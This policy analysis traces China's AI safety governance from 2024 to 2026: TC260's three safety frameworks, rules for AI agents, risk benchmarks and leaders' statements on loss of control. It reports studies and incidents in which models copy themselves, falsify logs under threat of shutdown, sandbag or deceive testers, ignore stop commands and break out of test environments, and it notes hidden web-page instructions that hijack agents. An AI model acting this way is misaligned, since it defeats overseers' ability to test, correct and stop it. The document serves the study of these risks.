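A rule about final decisions works well when an AI recommends something and a person approves it, as when a doctor reviews a diagnosis. It is harder to apply to AI agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks with little human direction. An agent may take thousands of small steps, none of which looks like a final decision. How well the rule covers agents therefore depends largely on which stages count as critical.

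Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in the Chinese literature, although TC260 had offered a broad one in 2021. The glossary distinguishes between a system no longer working according to rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to steer and manage it. Either can happen without the other, since operators may still be able to switch off a system that misbehaves, or may be unable to stop one that still does its job.

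### A sudden leap in intelligence

Framework 2.0 keeps the first edition's scenario of a self-aware AI that copies itself and competes with humanity for control. The scenario now begins with sudden "leaps" in intelligence beyond what anyone expected, which TC260 wrote that it could not rule out. The translation is from *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper *China Daily*.

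A sudden leap makes the scenario more worrying because it would leave little time to react. Most safety systems depend on warning signs. A developer tests a model, notices a dangerous ability while it is still weak, and adds protection before the next version. If the ability appears all at once, the developer may find out only when the system uses it. TC260's sentence still doesn't mention deception, and it gives no cause for such a leap, though in July Zheng had described a plausible one, in which AI takes charge of its own training.

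Parts of the scenario can already be tested. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory studied whether AI agents would copy themselves without being told to. In one experiment, an agent faced a surge in demand, so extra copies would help it do its job. In the other, its computing resources were being cut. The researchers checked whether the agent recognised a problem, formed an intention to copy itself, succeeded, and confirmed that the copy had served its purpose. Over half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. This suggests that an AI might copy itself for ordinary reasons, without the self-awareness in TC260's scenario. But the situations were staged, so the result doesn't mean that the models could escape from a well-secured data centre.

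### Weapons and open-weight models

Framework 2.0 also uses "loss of control" in a second sense, listing loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles as a risk. Here the danger comes from people misusing an AI that follows their instructions.

TC260 described two ways this could happen. Developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about such weapons. Some systems also look up documents while composing an answer (retrieval-augmented generation). Terrorists or extremists could use both to learn how to design, make and use weapons. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with both peaceful and military uses.

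They quote one countermeasure, keeping sensitive data about these weapons out of training. That would help with the first route but much less with the second, because a model can still find and explain a dangerous paper it wasn't trained on. A developer would also have to limit what the system can look up, or train it to refuse.

The passages on open-weight models describe two more problems. A flaw in a popular model can spread to every product that other companies build on it. Open models also make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", for example by removing the safeguards. Sheehan and Singer consider this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these dangers. The subject is sensitive because Chinese companies have released many of the world's leading open models with the government's general support.

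The proposed remedy is to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to another. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, and it would not stop criminals from modifying a sound model on purpose. Chinese regulation does not hinder them either. Chinese legal and industry experts, including people from Alibaba and DeepSeek, explained in *Science* that China's rules target companies that provide AI services and exempt research and the open release of models. Concordia AI reports that these experts saw possible "extreme risks" from misuse and recommended more caution with frontier models.

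### Grading risks and stopping a system

TC260 also introduced five grades of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), the grade depends on where and how widely people use an AI system and how intelligent it is. A translation app for tourists would presumably rank near the bottom, and an advanced agent that runs power grids across several provinces near the top.

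The second factor, a system's intelligence, is the important one for frontier AI. China's filing system for chatbots depends on their influence over public opinion, and the ethics rules list autonomous systems as high-risk only if people will use them in dangerous settings. Framework 2.0, by contrast, treats intelligence as a source of risk in itself. However, TC260 left the details to each sector's regulators. A health regulator can grade a diagnostic tool, but it isn't clear who should grade a general-purpose model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

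The safety guidelines now follow the life of an AI system, with more than 30 measures in all. Geopolitechs gives some examples:

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Ability to return to an earlier version |
| Deployment | Checks of outside tools for security flaws |
| Operation | Activity logs and watermarks on output |
| Use | Advice against entering sensitive data or relying on AI too much |

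TC260 proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker normally cuts a system off automatically when something crosses a set limit, whereas one-click control lets a person do it. Both are useful against an AI agent that starts deleting files or placing absurd orders, but they assume that the system runs on machines its operator controls. The same document described the spread of models whose parameters are public, and no single operator can switch off every copy of such a model.

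Other proposals include a system for assessing AI safety and shared risk databases. Framework 2.0 also adds a category for AI's wider effects on society, such as unemployment, electricity and water use, weaker independent learning, and emotional dependence on chatbots. TC260 expected demand for traditional labour to fall sharply, a much more direct statement than the first edition's vague reference to employment.

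### From the framework to standards

Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly for Chinese officials and companies, though it could be mainly a diplomatic document, since China published both editions with an official English translation. TC260 released it during China's Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, and not at the UN General Assembly a week later. The first edition had also led to work on domestic standards, which is probably better evidence that the framework is meant for a domestic audience.

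In January 2025, TC260 published a draft plan of 24 current and future standards to put the first edition of the framework into practice. Some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October. The draft also includes planned standards on loss of control, alignment and AI agents. One is a guide to building "guardrails" against loss of control, but Concordia AI could not establish whether anyone was working on it. In March, the industry ministry's standards committee published its own draft plan, which covers subjects including risk classification and the safety of agents. The committee aims to complete the standards within two or three years. Ten days after Framework 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks.

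On September 22, a week after the framework, TC260 issued a guide to AI emergencies that does not include the new principle. It covers harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, and sorts incidents into four levels of severity. The top level includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Under the guide, companies should prepare response teams, run drills, monitor their models and report significant incidents to regulators. They may also have to suspend a service or retrain a model.

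The guide has no category for a model that resists its operators or copies itself. A company could perhaps report such an event as a cyberattack, but the staff who wrote its emergency plan would have had no reason to prepare for it. Concordia AI expects the teams and reporting channels to be useful for more extreme risks later, which seems reasonable because a company that has practised shutting down a service can do so for any reason.

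### Commentary on human survival

Experts close to the government explained the new principle in stronger terms than those used in the scenario. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called it a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks in general to keeping technology under human control. Wang wrote that the framework aims to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. According to Jiang, Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology wrote that the principle must guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development.

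This is existential risk in the strict sense. Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's own website, so the regulator was at least comfortable with readers understanding the framework this way. But the commentary is not binding, and Wang works for a laboratory that has AI safety as one of its specialities. The CAC did not follow up in 2025 with a rule about threats to human survival.

Similar language appeared that November in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being*, a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led about 40 Chinese and foreign experts in writing it. Its safety chapter has a section on "Anticipating and Preventing Major Global Risks of AI", which calls for countries to reach a consensus on "uncontrollable risks that could threaten human survival and development",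 almost the same words as Hong's. The section covers weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence.

Their proposals go well beyond Framework 2.0. Countries would jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive areas of weapons research and share tools for testing models and giving early warning. They would also agree on emergency procedures for catastrophic risks, under which developers might have to suspend dangerous experiments or withdraw a model. The official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mention AI and don't mention AI safety. Concordia AI concludes that experts, not political leaders, were driving the discussion of frontier risks there.

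### Evidence of a lower priority

The legislature could have given these ideas legal force when it amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. But it put the new Article 20 in a chapter on how the state supports and promotes cybersecurity, rather than one on what companies must do. Concordia AI therefore reads the article as a policy signal that creates no new obligations for developers. The article also doesn't address the use of AI for cyberattacks, an obvious subject for a cybersecurity law.

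Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led the drafting of an unofficial model AI law, went much further. In an essay that autumn, Zhou called for a comprehensive AI law, followed by a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily halt the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI. Zhou's reason was that misaligned superintelligence might threaten human survival. Zhou wanted strict conditions on this power to prevent abuse, and acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagreed about whether a comprehensive law was needed.

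CAICT's report of November 24 is the clearest evidence that loss of control was not an urgent concern for everyone in the system. ChinAI notes that its four authors have links to CAICT, an AI industry alliance, the industry ministry and the police ministry. They ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology:

| Priority | Kind of risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High | Risks that already occur in current systems | Severe and likely |
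| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Less severe, but likely, with mature technology |
| Medium to low | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI | Very severe, but unlikely soon, with immature technology |
| Low | Uses still at the trial stage, or online threats of limited scope | Little threat so far |

The method in effect counts the immaturity of AGI twice, because that immaturity is also the main reason to think loss of control is unlikely soon. The method also suits dangers that people can correct after the first accident, and they could not correct a permanent AI takeover. CAICT partly allowed for this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

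CAICT's own tests had moved away from loss of control. In April 2024, its safety benchmark included tests of whether models sought power or showed hostility to humanity. The update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, where models make things up, and ChinAI found only hallucination tests in the part of the November report it had read.

CAICT did, however, test 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI for cyberattack risks, rating nine medium risk and two high risk. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without changes. The report does not discuss nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Concordia AI found this surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly warned in July that AI could help people misuse such technologies.

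The State Council Information Office's white paper on arms control, released three days later, describes the risks from combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses as "increasingly prominent". According to Concordia AI, this seems to be the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight that danger. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention risks from AI, although TC260 had named nuclear and biological weapons two months earlier. The white paper does call for keeping weapon systems under human control and for reducing AI's proliferation risks in general.

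The drafters may simply have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Other parts of the government have mentioned biological and nuclear dangers from AI. In September, vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu had told the UN Security Council that countries should cooperate to keep AI from terrorists and criminals, and that AI must stay under human control at all times. The white paper's omission of biological weapons is therefore weak evidence that Chinese leaders were unconcerned about them.

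## 2026: rules for AI agents and the third safety framework

In 2026 Chinese regulators turned their attention from chatbots to AI agents. The CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on agents in May. In September, TC260 published Framework 3.0, which treats models' deception of their testers as an existing problem. Its preface raises the question of whether humans will lose control of AI that improves itself. Both documents are guidance, so regulators would probably need other rules to punish a company that ignored them.

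### The Five-Year Plan

In March, the National People's Congress approved the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities for 2026 to 2030. The Party's Central Committee had settled the plan's direction in proposals the previous October. The proposals contain one sentence on AI governance, after a longer passage on using AI throughout the economy. In it, the committee called for improving laws, policies, rules for applying AI and ethical guidelines. The committee also listed AI among the emerging fields where the state should build up its national security capabilities, along with biology, nuclear technology, space and the deep sea.

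That list groups AI with other serious concerns, much as the 2025 emergency plan did. But neither passage describes a danger or gives developers a task, so officials could satisfy both with work on data leaks or foreign spying.

### How agents became a policy problem

The pressure for rules on agents came largely from OpenClaw, open-source software that lets an AI model operate a user's computer and accounts. It spread quickly in China early in the year. On February 5, the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database of "relatively high security risks" in some versions. In mid-March, CNCERT warned that web pages could contain hidden instructions that make the program leak data, that it could misread what its user wanted, and that some plug-ins were malicious. A week later, the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the program's nickname.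 The title got more than a million views on the social network RedNote, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China.

These warnings concerned hacking and error-prone software, not the possibility that OpenClaw would seek power. But an agent that a stranger can hijack with a web page is also outside its owner's control. Narrow permissions, activity logs and a way to stop the program are defences against both risks. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw safely. Thirteen Chinese companies had signed voluntary commitments on agent safety in early February, before most of the warnings.

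On March 20, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, WG9. Until then, a group that also covered quantum computing and other new technologies had handled most of this work. The chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose researchers had tested whether agents copy themselves without being told to. The four vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre that evaluates information security. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for ways to get countries to recognise each other's test results.

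The group's immediate agenda is more ordinary. TC260's priorities for 2026 are AI companions, agents, guardrails, data protection, grading the risks of AI applications, and assessing the maturity of companies' safety work. Standards on agents and guardrails could cover loss of control. Concordia AI, which has a stake in the new group as a member, thinks it may speed up national standards.

CAICT restored loss of control to its plans after leaving it out of its published tests in 2025. Its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released on February 10, has a frontier safety category covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. The first results were for agents that run on a user's own device. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe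 or malicious tasks.

### TC260's report on agents

That spring TC260 also published a 90-page report on agents. It covers how agents perceive their surroundings, plan, remember and act, and it identifies 11 security threats, with countermeasures for each. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, most of the report concerns near-term problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. But TC260 also proposed limits on how far an agent may act by itself, and mechanisms that let people intervene. These would help against an agent that pursues its task in ways its operator would never have approved.

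TC260 proposed eight new standards and wants six of them within one or two years. The list starts with a general security framework for agents and also includes standards for testing, connections between agents, and collaboration among several agents. Concordia AI sees this as a shift from one-off warnings to systematic governance.

Chinese experiments suggest that AI agents can also misbehave without being hijacked. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile tested ten leading models on tasks they could finish only by doing something malicious. Eight misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. Some falsified logs and hid errors under an apparent threat of shutdown. Others bent the rules to serve a particular client. Stronger reasoning did not reduce the misbehaviour but changed it from strategic deception to open rule-breaking accompanied by excuses.

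The only honest option in the dilemmas was to give up, so the figures don't estimate how often agents misbehave in an office. They do show that good security against outsiders isn't enough. A team at Fudan University found that weaker agents mostly caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones learned to make harmful actions look legitimate, which makes agents harder to monitor.

### The May guidelines: detecting, blocking and reversing

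In May, the CAC and other bodies issued joint guidelines on agents. Developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and the agent starts sending money to an unknown account. The company's monitoring software can detect the unusual payments. Someone can intervene by pausing the task or correcting the agent's instructions. The company can block further payments by withdrawing the agent's access to the bank. Recovery means getting the money back and repairing the accounts.

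Any response depends on discovering what an agent has done, which is hardest when the agent disguises its actions. Recovery is also limited, because a company can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't recall a trade secret that an agent has posted online.

The guidelines list data poisoning (tampering with a system's training data), manipulation of algorithms, system vulnerabilities and "operational loss of control" as security risks. They also state that users should keep final authority over an agent's autonomous decisions. Framework 2.0 had a similar rule for "critical stages", and both rules leave it unclear which of an agent's steps count as decisions.

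A voluntary guide from June gives a partial answer. Xinhuanet, the state news agency's website, wrote it with CAICT and others for agents that work as assistants. Under the guide, a person must review high-risk operations and, in financial services, every operation that moves money. An AI's medical advice cannot replace a licensed doctor's. A person would therefore approve a payment but not the many small steps that led to it. This seems sensible, as long as developers can tell in advance which operations are dangerous.

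The June guide also grades assistants from L1, for basic compliance, to L5, for those that can withstand advanced and persistent attackers. Assessors check documents and settings and try to break into the system. The grades measure how well an assistant is protected, not how dangerous its own abilities are, so a very capable model could earn a high grade. The guide is partly an advertisement, because it recommends connecting assistants to an authoritative body of knowledge and gives Xinhua's archive as the example.

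Reuters writes that the May guidelines "require" developers to act, but guidelines normally rank below departmental rules. The CAC's binding rule from that spring, issued on April 10 with four other agencies, concerns AI companions. Its requirement for human control was weakened between the draft and the final version. The draft required a human to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user was thinking of suicide. The final rule requires companies to take "necessary intervention measures" and reach a guardian or emergency contact, which is easier for a company with millions of users. It is stricter about children and bans virtual partners for minors.

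### Scholars' drafts of an AI law

While regulators worked on agents, three groups of legal scholars published proposals for the general AI law that China still lacks. Two of the groups wrote explicitly about extreme risk.

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences group has the longest record. According to Legal 500, its model law includes a dedicated AI regulator, special obligations for foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) and a licensing system for high-risk activities. In early 2026 the group outlined ten changes for a fourth version. One addresses the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models and would require developers to monitor and assess risks and take technical measures to prevent catastrophic crises, whether from loss of control or from failures that spread between systems. Another would extend these duties to agents.

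This duty would close the largest gap in the existing rules because it would depend on how dangerous a model is rather than whether the public can use it. A regulator with licensing powers could also enforce it. The outline does not specify how a developer would prove that it had prevented a kind of crisis that has not happened before.

Scholars centred on the China University of Political Science and Law published a list of ten research topics, which state media shared widely. They argued that as AI grows more capable, its risks change from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme". They want safety standards for frontier technology, early warnings, emergency procedures and rules on who is responsible for extreme risks. The two groups increasingly share members, which may explain why their proposals are converging.

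A third group, at Nanjing University, released a 13-page "basic law" on April 9 that would leave most details to later regulations. It would ban certain uses of AI, such as terrorism, mass unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of children. Its high-risk list covers mainly sensitive uses, such as medicine and court judgments. It also includes systems whose capacity for automated decisions, mass dissemination or cross-border spread might trigger a systemic risk. A powerful open-weight model could fall under that wording.

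The state seems in no hurry to choose among them. In April, two articles in state media argued that conditions for a unified law "are not ripe" and that a systematic law is "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. In August, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, but research is an early stage, and the foreign ministry does not write domestic laws. No official draft is public yet, and experts were still publishing their own in October.

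For now, the scholars' clauses are most likely to matter as material that officials can borrow. The CAC already has another way to exert influence, through TC260's annual framework. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that the regulator had relied on this framework to keep its influence rather than rushing to issue new binding law after its generative AI rules.

### The CAC's warning and the third framework

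By September 10, the CAC itself had warned about loss of control and about risks involving both AI and biology, according to AI Safety in China. The warning imposed no duty on laboratories, but it is better evidence of official concern than the 2025 commentary on the CAC's website, which outside experts wrote.

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on September 14, at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. The official announcement, Xinhuanet's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the CAC's own data and technology centre among the bodies that helped write it, along with research institutes and companies. The CAC guided the work, as it had for Framework 2.0.

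The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) explains why a new edition was needed after only a year. Models can plan longer tasks and remember more, agents can work across several applications, and ordinary people can buy phones with agents built in. The preface says that because AI has moved from answering questions to performing tasks, dangers once confined to cyberspace can now reach the physical world.

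TC260 then wrote that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models optimise their own learning and recursively improve themselves. It said people should therefore pay attention to whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed human foresight and control.

This could be the cause of the sudden leap in intelligence that Framework 2.0 warned of but did not explain. The wording is close to Zheng Nanning's in the Shanghai speech of July 2025, though TC260 may have taken the idea from one of many other researchers.

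TC260 described the acceleration as already visible and left only the outcome open. But the preface calls for vigilance, which a developer could exercise while building self-improving AI as fast as possible.

### Human survival, with innovation first

TC260's principles still make innovation the first priority and risk prevention the starting point and ultimate goal, as in Framework 1.0. In the same paragraph, TC260 calls for active research on shared norms for handling catastrophic risks from AI. The principles do not define "catastrophic" or give a date for the norms, and the call for research does not limit what companies may build.

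In Framework 3.0's principle on tolerance and prudence, TC260 called for timely measures against threats in a list that begins with the public's lawful rights, the public interest and national security, and ends with human survival and development. Hong Yanqing and other commentators had used almost the same phrase about human survival in 2025 to explain the purpose of Framework 2.0. Its presence in the principles of Framework 3.0 makes it hard to argue that Chinese standards bodies use "AI safety" to mean only censorship and data protection.

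The same principle gives developers room for error. It supports regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can try out a new technology under supervision and correct its mistakes without the usual penalties. This is a good way to find faults in a delivery robot, but it would be a poor way to learn about a threat to human survival, since people may not get a second attempt. The safety of the approach therefore depends heavily on which systems regulators exclude from sandboxes.

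The third framework keeps preventing loss of control as a separate principle and covers it in more detail than in 2025. TC260 singled out runaway behaviour by agents as a prominent risk. It called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Xi Jinping had listed the same measures in the same order at WAIC in July, in MIRI's translation. The passage therefore reflects the leadership's line, and may be weaker evidence of what TC260's engineers had concluded independently.

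### Models that deceive their testers

The chapter on risks differs most from the earlier editions. TC260 listed behaviour that departs from expectations under model safety, alongside made-up answers. To complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain access and outside resources without permission, and get round its safeguards. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

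TC260 supported this with examples from industry reports. Some models had kept working after users told them to stop. Others had performed worse on purpose or concealed their actions when they noticed they were being tested. Some had also broken out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores.

TC260 did not name any of these models. At least two similar incidents occurred that summer. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and intruded into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In August, Kimi K3 got around the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. Kimi K3 came from the Chinese company Moonshot, so Chinese officials could hardly treat the problem as an American one.

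The two earlier frameworks described a self-aware AI that seeks power. In the new passage, the model's only goal is to finish a task or get a high score, and people are in the way. This scenario is much closer to what researchers have observed, and developers can test for it. The passage also includes deception, which TC260 had left out of both earlier scenarios.

Deception by a model undermines safety tests. The question banks in the CAC's filing process, for instance, work only if a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. If a model can recognise a test, a good score may not reflect how it behaves in use. TC260 acknowledged that deception challenges the validity of safety evaluations as well as people's ability to control and interrupt a model.

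Another entry attributes unreliable safeguards to weak alignment during training, which keeps a model from properly learning its safety rules. TC260 criticized both closed and open models. The developer of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, and outsiders can't easily audit them. Anyone can weaken or remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy. Both criticisms are fair, but the problem with closed models is easier to solve because a government can order a company to allow audits.

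### From agents to cyberattacks

Framework 3.0 has separate sections for agents, for robots and other AI-controlled machines, and for AI's effects on cybersecurity. An agent may gain too much access, misunderstand its goal, use a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or act on a corrupted memory. Robots can also cause injuries and damage. When many machines work together, as in a warehouse or a fleet of vehicles, one machine's fault can spread through the group.

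The cybersecurity section links these everyday faults to very large harms. TC260 warned that people with little skill can use AI to mount complex attacks, while defences built on fixed rules fall behind. It also described how an agent with a legitimate task could meet an obstacle, form the intention to attack, and break into another system without any malicious person behind it. TC260 wrote that in serious cases this could cause large-scale incidents without warning.

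In this account, weak constraints on the model, poor isolation and a lack of real-time monitoring turn a bad line of reasoning into a real attack. This is more useful to a safety team than the 2024 scenario because it identifies weaknesses the team can fix. TC260 added that advanced models had repeatedly carried out simulated multi-step attacks and got past the limits of their test environments.

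The framework still uses *anquan* broadly. Its list of risks still includes foreign export controls on chips and software, under supply chain security. It lists AI's possible escape from human control separately, among AI's secondary effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. The separation is a little artificial, since a model that does not stop when told to is a small case of escape from human control.

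### Who should do what

TC260 kept Framework 2.0's grading of risks and called for safeguards to match each risk's grade. One appendix sets out the grading principles. Another, on managing the risks of agents, takes up nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages, which suggests that agents had become a higher priority.

Companies carry the main responsibility, and should build safety into a product from its design to its retirement. Government departments are to improve rules, standards and monitoring. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the drafting bodies, described three layers of checks in China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). A company assesses itself, a third party verifies the result, and regulators carry out spot checks. Outside verification would improve on the filing process, where companies may do the whole assessment themselves.

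In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said China still needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of guardrails. If those tests are not yet routine, the much harder tests for models that hide their abilities are unlikely to be.

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said the framework is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). TC260's earlier technical document on chatbots became hard to ignore in the same way, although that document also had pass marks and a place in the filing process.

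In a fuller Chinese version, Chinese Press's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer told Wen that the framework also sets red lines by naming prohibited conduct in downloading and using open-source models. The framework is voluntary, so these red lines aren't binding until a law or rule repeats them. People who download a model to remove its safeguards are also unlikely to consult the guidelines first.

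### October: the courts and export controls

Companies may have more to fear from the courts. That autumn, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on liability for harm caused by AI. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that a company providing generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault. But according to the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. The standard is stricter for AI with a physical body, such as a robot.

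This gives the year's guidance a possible route into law. A developer whose agent emptied a customer's bank account might have to explain why it could not detect or block the payments, and a court could use the May guidelines or Framework 3.0 to decide what a careful company would have done. Whether judges will use them that way is still unknown. Liability also works best for ordinary accidents, because damages are of little use after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or leaves nobody to sue.

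The October export controls on AI came from a different concern, foreign access to China's most advanced models. Since June, the commerce ministry had led private talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting that access for both open and closed models. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. In July, Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that officials were also consulting chip companies about advanced technologies more generally.

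Many foreign developers build on Chinese open-weight models and feared losing them. Concordia AI concluded on October 29 that the new controls do not mean the end of open-weight releases.

Unlike the generative AI rules, export controls could in principle restrain a dangerous release. But they cover only what leaves the country, so they would not stop a laboratory in Beijing from building a model it could not control. A commerce ministry may well consider a model's commercial or strategic value before its danger. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, of Tongji University's law school, have proposed something closer to a safety test, in which a permanent centre would assess open models and sort them by capability and by how far they can spread. The top tier would be for highly capable models that pose a serious threat in the wrong hands. The two scholars did not think open models urgently needed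 regulation yet, but warned that a jump in capabilities could change this quickly.

### The three frameworks compared

TC260 wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to build agreement among governments, companies, researchers and individuals, according to its introduction. Later editions address the same broad audience, but each describes more concretely than the last how people might lose control of AI.

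| | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) | Framework 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A future AI gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence; people also misuse AI's knowledge of weapons | Models deceive testers, hide abilities and refuse instructions; agents launch cyberattacks; progress may outrun human control |
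| Causes named | None for the attempt to seize control | None for the leap; for weapons, broad training data and document searches | Pursuit of a task at any cost, weak alignment, poor isolation and monitoring, recursive self-improvement |
| Measures proposed | Emergency controls in key sectors; a register of very capable systems | Final decisions by humans at critical stages; circuit breakers and one-click control; five risk grades | Safeguards matched to risk; regulatory sandboxes; monitoring, warning and emergency response; a risk framework for agents; research on norms for catastrophic risk |
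| Parties addressed | Developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the public | Those who develop, deploy, operate and use AI; regulators in each sector | Model developers, service providers and users, with roles for government, industry bodies and the public |

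## 2026: what leaders and the Party press said, and the talks with the United States

In July 2026 Xi Jinping told an international audience in Shanghai that AI must always stay under human control. In November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI could threaten human survival. In between, China's security minister and a Party newspaper seemed more worried about American AI companies than about AI escaping control. The Chinese and American governments also agreed to resume talks on AI after a break of about two years, though neither has said clearly in public what the talks should produce.

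### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi gave the WAIC keynote on July 17, 2026, for the first time in the conference's nine-year history, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of Asia Society essays by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026). Premier Li Qiang had opened the conference in 2025. Xi made four proposals to other governments, on innovation, safety, cultural diversity and global governance.

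The safety proposal takes up three sentences of the official text of Xi's speech, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026). Xi wanted AI to become a tool that people can trust. He asked governments to take its "intrinsic and derivative" risks seriously, to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. He then asked them to oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI and any country putting its own security above that of others. He presumably had American export controls on chips in mind.

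Xi did not explain what he meant by "intrinsic and derivative" (内生和衍生) risks. Intrinsic risks arise inside the technology, as when a model makes up answers or hides its abilities. Derivative risks come from the technology's effects on the world, such as unemployment. TC260 divides risks in a similar way, and Framework 3.0 includes forms of loss of control in both categories. If Xi meant the same division, both terms cover some loss-of-control risks, along with many lesser problems.

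He returned to the danger in his closing remarks, saying that the faster AI develops, the more promptly measures against loss of control (*shikong*) must improve. In the same speech he repeated the 2018 formula "safe, reliable and controllable", which Sheehan reads as mainly about national security and sovereign control. "Loss of control" is harder to read that way, because a model that a Chinese company trained on Chinese chips would be under sovereign control, but its operators could still lose control of it.

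The speech made China's position on human control more prominent but didn't change it. Human control was already part of the Initiative that Xi launched in 2023. According to Graylin and colleagues, one leading AI safety researcher at the conference joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

Xi was much more specific about development aid than about preventing *shikong* (loss of control). He promised 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups, and a Chinese weather-warning system in 30 countries. He gave no figures or deadlines for preventing *shikong* and announced no new institution to work on it.

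### The "questions of the age"

Early in the speech Xi put four "questions of the age" to the world: how people should live with machines that have begun to think, how to guarantee safety once algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when divides keep widening.

Party writers have quoted these questions ever since to introduce very different worries, including on *Qiushi*'s website. On July 19, a commentary by the site's own commentator praised Xi's image of AI as a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The risks it listed were biased algorithms, information cocoons and the misuse of data, and it did not mention human survival.

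Five days later the same website published a commentary about loss of control, signed Zhong Yan. OpenAI had just identified GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model as the agents behind the July intrusion at Hugging Face. The models had been looking for material about a hacking test they were taking. Zhong compared them to a pupil who climbs out of the exam room to search the teacher's desk for the answers.

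Zhong's explanation is better than most in the official texts. The models bore no malice, Zhong wrote, and were only removing obstacles to their task. An AI that keeps pursuing a goal with enough tools can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations and produce an outcome its designers never imagined, even if everything it says is safe. The same reasoning counts against Framework 2.0's rule on final decisions.

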